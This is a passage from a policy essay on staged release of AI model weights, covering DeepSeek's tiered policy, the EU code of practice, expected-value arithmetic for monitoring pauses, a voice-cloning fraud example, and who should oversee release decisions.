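X averages 60, compared with 62.5 for the open-weight model and about 75 for the hosted one, so it would look safe to publish on an overall ranking. But TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek sets tiers separately for each area, so it would notice that X is the best of the three at manipulating people. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek would have to document a safety margin for manipulation, and X would have to meet the L2 conditions for cyberattacks. DeepSeek could still approve X for hosted access, where its filters would be in place.

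Suppose DeepSeek retrains X and its manipulation score falls from 78 to 75. That is one point below the leading hosted model, so X moves down to L2 and no longer needs the documented margin. But if the test has an error of four points either way, the fall could be due to chance, and a model near a boundary could change tier just because someone ran the test again.

### When other developers move the boundary

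X can also change tier without any retraining. Suppose DeepSeek keeps the original version, which scores 78 for manipulation, and six months later another company's hosted model reaches 88. X drops from L3 to L2. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that scores 80, X drops to L1 for manipulation, even though it is as good at manipulating people as before.

A developer can reasonably base the decision on a comparison with models that are already available. Once anyone can download a model that scores 80, withholding one that scores 78 protects almost nobody. The developer also doesn't have to predict how much harm a given score would cause, which nobody does well. Outsiders can check much of the comparison because they can run the open-weight models and send requests to the hosted ones.

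The argument works best for the boundary between L1 and L2, which depends on weights that people already have. Even there, a weaker model could add a good deal of risk if it runs on a laptop and the stronger model needs computers that few people own. The boundary also only moves up, because nobody can recall published weights. Each L2 model that a developer approves and publishes becomes the new baseline for everyone else, so the least cautious developer ends up setting the level at which the others can publish after only a standard assessment. AI21 Labs and the Grover team reasoned similarly in 2019, when they used other developers' releases to guide their own.

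The argument is weaker for the boundary between L2 and L3. A company that hosts a dangerous model can filter requests and close accounts, so the existence of that model does not make it safe to publish weights that are nearly as capable. If the leading hosted models gain 10 points a year in some area and DeepSeek stays nine months behind, its models will always be 7.5 points short of L3. The strictest tier will never apply to them, even though they will gain 40 points in four years.

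Progress at other companies loosens DeepSeek's rule by raising this boundary, but the boundary can also move down. If the companies with the leading hosted models withdrew them out of caution, DeepSeek would compare its candidates with weaker models, more candidates would fall into L3, and the rule would become stricter.

DeepSeek's red lines, which don't depend on how its rivals score, are a partial safeguard. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports five kinds of red line across the four areas. They are based on a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and depend on where a model will run, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. DeepSeek has to do this analysis for models in L2 or L3, but not for those in L1. So if a rival publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one without checking whether it crosses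 the line too.

Cheng reports that DeepSeek also plans to record a release's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk, which bears on the problem of small steps. OpenAI considered only the marginal contribution when it called a gain of 0.19 points low. Recording the cumulative contribution is an improvement, although DeepSeek has announced no limit on it.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole society. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. A company that signs it commits to assessing and reducing such risks throughout a model's life. The company must also write a framework explaining how it will keep the risks acceptable, follow and update that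 framework, and notify the AI Office, the EU body that assesses compliance.

The code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, alongside others such as filtering a model's output. A company can therefore follow the code without ever releasing anything in stages. The code also doesn't set a common result that would stop every company's next stage. Each company decides what level of risk it will accept and has to justify that choice.

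The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), hosted on the website of the evaluation group METR, defines tiers of risk by a model's capabilities, lists the safeguards for each tier and explains how the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. One of the security requirements no longer applies to models weaker than an open-weight model that is already available, so other developers' releases can loosen the framework.

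### Who decides, and what they can take back

| Rule | Threshold | Judge | Evidence | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-2 | None published | OpenAI | Partner research, reader surveys, detection tests, forum monitoring | Nothing once a version was public |
| Thinking Machines | No material risk beyond existing open-weight models, for Inkling; none yet for moving between steps | Thinking Machines | Its own tests, four outside testers, hostile fine-tuning | Every step before the weights |
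| DeepSeek | Comparison with other models; an unspecified safety margin for L3 | Internal committee | Tests in four areas, without server-side filters | Hosted access, but not weights |
| EU code | Set by each company | The company, with the AI Office assessing compliance | The company's risk assessments over the model's life | Depends on the measures it chooses |

Only the European code gives an outside authority a formal role, but that authority does not choose the threshold. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law, so the AI Office could still object to a company that kept to its own framework.

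According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts when it thinks it necessary. Several members presumably want the model released. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, which should help keep the test results unbiased, but the committee can still approve a release despite bad results. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep to rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

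Outsiders could check some of DeepSeek's decisions. With every new model, the company plans to publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for the release. Anyone could then repeat the comparison and see whether the model belonged in the tier DeepSeek had chosen, though by then the weights would be public. L3 models most need outside scrutiny but would be the hardest for outsiders to check, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits to assess their safety margin and, according to ChinaTechNews, has not promised to publish its full analysis.

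The policy may no longer be in force. On 4 December, a day after it was published, Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and reported no explanation. DeepSeek may be correcting the document, or it may have reconsidered the policy.

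## How to design stages whose results can change the decision

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek have each partly explained how they decide on releases, but none appears to have published an estimate of how likely its tests or monitoring are to catch a danger. A stage's value depends largely on that likelihood, because pausing matters only if some result would change what the developer does.

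### What a stage is worth

Suppose a developer has trained a small and a large version of a model. Publishing the large one brings a benefit of 10 units. If it turns out to be dangerous, it also does 100 units of harm, and the developer estimates the chance of that at 15%. Immediate release is therefore worth 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −5 on average. Keeping the model private is worth 0, so without more evidence the developer should not release it. Release becomes worthwhile only if the chance of danger falls below 10%, because at 10% the average harm equals the benefit.

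The developer could instead publish the small version, watch what people do with it, and release the large one only if monitoring finds nothing wrong. If monitoring would catch a danger with probability 0.8 and never raises a false alarm, it finds nothing 88% of the time. That is the sum of an 85% chance that the model is safe and a 3% chance that it is dangerous but monitoring misses the danger. The plan's expected value is 0.88 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 5.8.

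If monitoring would catch only one danger in ten, a pause with no alarm lowers the chance of danger from 15% to just 13.7%, and releasing the model afterwards is worth about −3.7. The developer should therefore keep the model private whether or not there is an alarm, as it would have done without the stage.

| Chance that monitoring catches a danger | Chance of danger after a quiet pause | Value of releasing after a quiet pause | Value of the whole plan |
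|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.7% | −3.7 | 0 (the model stays private) |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.4% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 10 | 8.5 |

In general, let *B* be the benefit, *L* the harm, *p* the chance of danger and *q* the detection probability. Releasing only after a quiet pause is worth

*B*(1 − *pq*) − *pL*(1 − *q*).

With the figures above, this comes to −5 + 13.5*q*, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.37.

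The stage itself also lowers the plan's average value. If the model is dangerous, the small version may do a tenth of the harm of the large one, which takes 1.5 off the average. If one safe model in ten sets off a false alarm and the developer cancels the release, that takes off another 0.85. The plan is then worth about 3.5, and monitoring has to catch at least 54% of dangers for the plan to be worth anything. About 41% of alarms would be false, but the developer would still be right to stop after an alarm, because the chance of danger would be 59%, far above the 10% at which release stops being worthwhile.

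A developer that is initially more optimistic has less to gain from a stage. If it puts the chance of danger at 5%, immediate release is worth 5, and a stage with a detection probability of 0.1 raises that to 5.45. A delay that loses 5% of the benefit would cancel the gain. OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2019.

These values of *p* and *L* are invented, because nobody knows the true ones for a new model. The calculation is still useful before a release because it shows roughly how good the monitoring has to be to justify a pause.

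### Naming the harm and choosing the first version

Any design has to start from a particular harm, because an email provider and a bank would notice different kinds of misuse. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses voice cloning as its main example. Voice cloning has good uses, such as translating speech, but it can also be used for telephone fraud. Suppose the developer's model clones voices, and the developer worries that criminals will phone people in the voice of a relative who needs money.

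It should also describe the criminals. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time someone is prepared to spend. Zhang compares this to the plan medical researchers file before a trial, which stops them from choosing what to measure after seeing the results. Here the developer might describe a gang that already makes scam calls, employs one programmer, can spend a few thousand dollars and wants a return within months.

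Publishing such a description could give people ideas for causing harm, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard. The risk is small for voice fraud, which criminals had already tried by 2019. For a harm that few people have thought of, the developer could file the details with an outside body and publish only that it had done so.

The first version must be weak enough for the developer to tolerate its misuse but good enough for criminals to want it. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe three steps to lasting harm. Criminals have to learn of a capability (awareness), turn it into something that works (deployment), and find it profitable enough to keep using (sustained use). Voice cloning fits easily into existing scams because gangs already have scripts and callers. Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning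 it into an easy-to-use product. A capability that nobody has misused yet may therefore be one step from widespread harm or many steps away.

Before releasing a voice-cloning model, a developer can test the first version by playing cloned voices over the telephone to people who know the speaker. If hardly anyone is fooled, criminals have no use for the model, and the developer will almost certainly see no misuse before the next stage. A better first version might fool most listeners but need ten minutes of recorded speech, so criminals could not copy a stranger from a short clip.

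Some harms have no suitable first version. A model capable enough to attract someone planning a biological attack would already be too dangerous to publish, and a weaker one wouldn't attract them, so the pause after its release would reveal nothing about that risk. Public stages suit harms that occur as many small incidents people can recover from, such as spam, fake reviews and most fraud.

### Fixing the stop condition and the window

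*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes staged release as publishing a larger model only if nobody observes "meaningful" misuse of the smaller one. The developer has to set a numerical threshold for "meaningful" before the pause begins, or it can decide afterwards that any misuse fell short. The voice developer might promise to hold back the large version if investigators confirm three frauds that used the small one, or a single fraud above a stated sum.

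The rule also needs a condition about monitoring. In the example, the developer should hold the model back if it cannot show that its monitoring would have caught at least 54% of dangers. Otherwise the developer could meet the rule by monitoring less carefully.

Ovadya and Whittlestone list several ways to time a release. A developer can set a date, review the risk at intervals (every two months, for example), or wait for an outside event. They note that a staged release can run on a fixed timetable, but then the developer releases the large version on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. Regular reviews are better, perhaps combined with waiting for an event that would make the harm less likely. For voice fraud, that might be telephone companies making it harder to fake a caller's number.

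The length of the window depends on how long misuse takes to discover. Assuming a median delay of 26 weeks from release to discovery and the exponential distribution used earlier for GPT-2, the developer needs about 30 weeks to reach a detection probability of 54% if all misuse is eventually discovered, and about 56 weeks if only 70% is. If half or less is ever discovered, no window is long enough to reach 54%.

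### Monitoring that someone has tested

OpenAI's staff read forums in 2019, but a gang running telephone scams would be unlikely to discuss its work there. Banks see the payments such a gang receives, telephone companies see its calling patterns, and the police hear from its victims. The developer of a voice model should pay for investigators at these organisations and give them tools to recognise the model's output.

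Tse and colleagues suggest that developers that have published weights can look for indirect signs of misuse by studying how people abuse similar models on hosted services, sharing warnings with other developers, and watching public model-sharing sites for altered versions. Altered versions matter because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for people who could not have done it themselves. Tse and colleagues accept that developers will still miss much of the misuse.

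The developer can estimate the detection probability by planting cases. During the pause, it could hire people to run 40 imitation frauds against volunteers, without telling the investigators which cases are fake. If the investigators find 32, the true rate is probably between 64% and 91%, which is good enough. If they find 24, it could be anywhere from 43% to 75%, so the result would not be good enough. The measured rate is likely to be too high, because real criminals may hide in ways the planners did not imagine.

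At the end of the pause, a developer that found nothing should report that result along with where it searched, for how many weeks, which kinds of criminal the search could have detected, and what share of planted cases it found. Readers could then start from their own estimate of the danger and work out how much the result should change it. The report should come out some weeks before the large version, so that someone can point out a mistake while the release can still be changed.

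Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Strictly speaking, he is right, and no number of planted cases will change that. A developer can still make a better decision without proof of safety, but it needs to know how much to lower its estimate of the danger when a test finds none.

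### When the small version lacks the dangerous ability

The example so far assumes that the small version shares any danger in the large one, which is the weakest assumption in any release staged by size. A larger model may have an ability that the smaller one lacks, and people cannot misuse that ability during the pause, however long it lasts.

A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as the model grows. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), individual abilities can't be forecast in the same way because they can change suddenly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after a division. Small language models seem unable to do it, but accuracy suddenly starts to rise once training takes more than about 10²² arithmetic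 operations. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes other tests on which only models trained with a great deal of computing do better than guessing.

Suppose monitoring in the example would catch 80% of dangers that the small version shares, but a dangerous large version shares its danger with the small one only half the time. The overall detection probability is then 40%, and the plan's value falls from 5.8 to 0.4, even before subtracting the costs of the stage.

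*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends releasing larger and larger versions of a model through hosted access to learn how people would misuse it if they had its weights. It also warns that new abilities can appear in advanced models without any sign of them in smaller ones, but doesn't reconcile this with the recommendation. Releasing successive versions can reveal misuses that all of them make possible to some degree, but the earlier versions can't reveal misuses that depend on an ability only the last one has.

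A model's success at a harmful task can seem to jump suddenly even when its skill at each step has improved steadily. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the fraud about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35%. A developer that tested only complete frauds would see nothing for a long while and then a leap, whereas one that scored each step would have seen steady progress. Testing the parts of a harmful task separately is an easy precaution, though it won't help if one of the parts depends on an ability that appears abruptly.

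Fine-tuning can also give some warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Snell and others, who found that fine-tuning on a task lets less capable models do it. They measured how this effect depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. They could then use small models alone to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

This suggests a limit on the size of each step. OpenAI trained every GPT-2 model on the same text, so training compute probably grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Each model was two or three times the size of the one before, which is within the range of Snell's method, but the largest was about twelve times the size of the smallest. A developer that had tested only the 124-million-parameter version could not have used the method to forecast the full model. Meta's nearly sixfold step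 from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters would also have been too large if both models were trained on the same amount of text.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared models with their safeguards in place and the same models with the safeguards removed. The difference in dangerous ability grew with model size in both families tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. If this holds more widely, tests that remove the safeguards from a small version will underestimate what an attacker gains by removing them from the large one. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested only two families and estimated the ability to answer dangerous questions partly from harmless ones.

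### Studying the large version before its release

The best remedy is to study the large version itself while it is still private. The voice developer could lend it to a university for a controlled trial. Researchers would make imitation scam calls to volunteers, choosing at random whether the small or the large version supplied the voice, and count how many agreed to send money. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who agreed, they would need about 700 calls with each version.

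The trial measures how much more harm the large version could do if people chose to misuse it, but not whether criminals want to use it, because the callers in the trial are following instructions. The record of how people have used the small version since its public release gives some evidence of that. If criminals ignored the small version although it fooled most listeners, and the large one fools barely more, the developer has a fairly good case for releasing the large version. If criminals took up the small version eagerly and the large one works much better, the developer has a good case for withholding it.

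For an open-weight release, the developer should also run its tests on altered copies of the model. OpenAI and Thinking Machines did this with hostile fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues would add other changes that users commonly make, such as merging two models, compressing one, or training a new model on its output. They would also repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the training data, the tools a model can use, or the release method. Testing only the unaltered model is not enough because, according to their review of safeguards, some leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

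Widening access to one model in steps, as Thinking Machines proposes, also avoids extrapolating from small models to large ones. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, defines staged release this way. Solaiman lists staged release as one of six levels of access, from fully closed through hosted access to fully open. It fits a little awkwardly there, because the other levels describe how much people can do with a model and staging describes how that changes over time. But a developer can use the other levels as the steps of a staged release.

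*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* proposes a useful stop condition for these steps. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards during hosted access to prevent harm, that is evidence against publishing the weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Under this rule, 50 fixes in three months would be a reason to keep the weights private, even though a developer would normally count each successful fix as progress.

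Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages but does not seem to have announced what result would have kept the weights private. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got hosted access, and the weights followed once the safety evaluations were complete. The order was sensible, but Z.ai published the weights with safeguards that were still weak.

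### Who should run the stages

OpenAI chose its own partners in 2019, which left it open to suspicion of favouritism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by a research centre at Stanford University, proposes giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board" or to government auditors. The board would pick researchers from a range of disciplines and parts of society. It would also protect researchers who publish unflattering findings, because the developer could no longer take away their access.

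Having a board decide who studies the model would fix a real weakness, but the board would not decide whether the next version goes ahead. A developer could therefore give its harshest critics full access and then ignore their findings.

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in more detail. A developer announces that a model is available for research, and applicants submit two or three pages on what they want to study and how they will manage the risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, assess each application. The board makes a recommendation and the developer decides, but everyone can see when the developer has overruled the board. Liang and colleagues also want access to widen only when certain conditions are met, such as a minimum period for analysis and a safety standard. They do not set the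 standard, since they expect norms to develop from many individual cases.

*How to design an AI ethics board* would let a board review particular releases or commission outsiders to do so. The board's influence would depend on its expertise, its budget and whether its decisions bind the company. Few companies would willingly give outsiders a veto over their products, but some might let a board rule only on whether the evidence has met a stop condition that the developer wrote. The board could also plant the test cases, so that the developer's investigators would not know what to look for.

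These stages need funding. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone found researchers vetting applicants for their models by looking them up on Google, and urged funders to support proper vetting systems and expert reviews. They deliberately did not recommend a particular release policy, so their list of options is more useful for designing a stage than for deciding when to use one.

Two more recent proposals try to specify when developers should stage a release. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open but have developers keep a "staged-release playbook" for the most capable. Above a certain threshold, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to its health data. Others could work with the model in a closed environment without seeing the weights. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government safety institutes, but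 acknowledge that the institutes' priorities differ considerably between countries.

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones and recommend staged or restricted release for yellow models. To place a model, a developer weighs what it can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could cope. They want one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. An overall judgement is realistic because the same ability is less dangerous where defences are strong, but the result is hard to check because two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones.

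### Cost, unequal access and rivals

The voice developer's plan calls for a pause of 30 weeks or more, paid investigators, 40 imitation frauds and a trial with 1,400 calls. A large company can afford that, but a university group or a collective like EleutherAI probably can't. If governments required it of everyone, they would strengthen the biggest companies, which many supporters of open weights most want to avoid. Limiting the full procedure to models above a threshold would help. A common fund for monitoring would also help, since the same investigators at a bank could watch for several developers' models at once.

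Staged release also favours people with connections. After GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues warned that sharing models privately should not leave researchers with little computing power much worse off. A neutral board would choose who gets early access more fairly, but everyone else would still be months behind. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* adds that the few teams able to build such models could never think of every useful application or every test worth running. It judges that the benefits of release outweigh the harm from people who can use a model but not build one, though it gives no figures and was written in 2021 about much weaker models.

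The hardest objection to answer is what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem, in which some developers hold back while others publish anyway and gain an advantage. Suppose a competitor releases an equally good voice model in week 10. Most of the harm would then happen whatever the first developer does, so the harm added by releasing its own large version might fall from 100 to 20. At the original 15% chance of danger, immediate release is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, and the developer should stop waiting.

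The plan should allow for another developer releasing an equally good model. It should judge whether a model is equally good by how well it does the harmful task, since Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 had as many parameters as the original but performed far worse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests regulating the whole industry so that cautious developers do not lose customers to less cautious ones, but a national law would not bind a competitor abroad. A developer that expects to be only ten weeks ahead cannot complete a 30-week stage before others catch up, and would do better to spend those ten weeks testing the large version in private.
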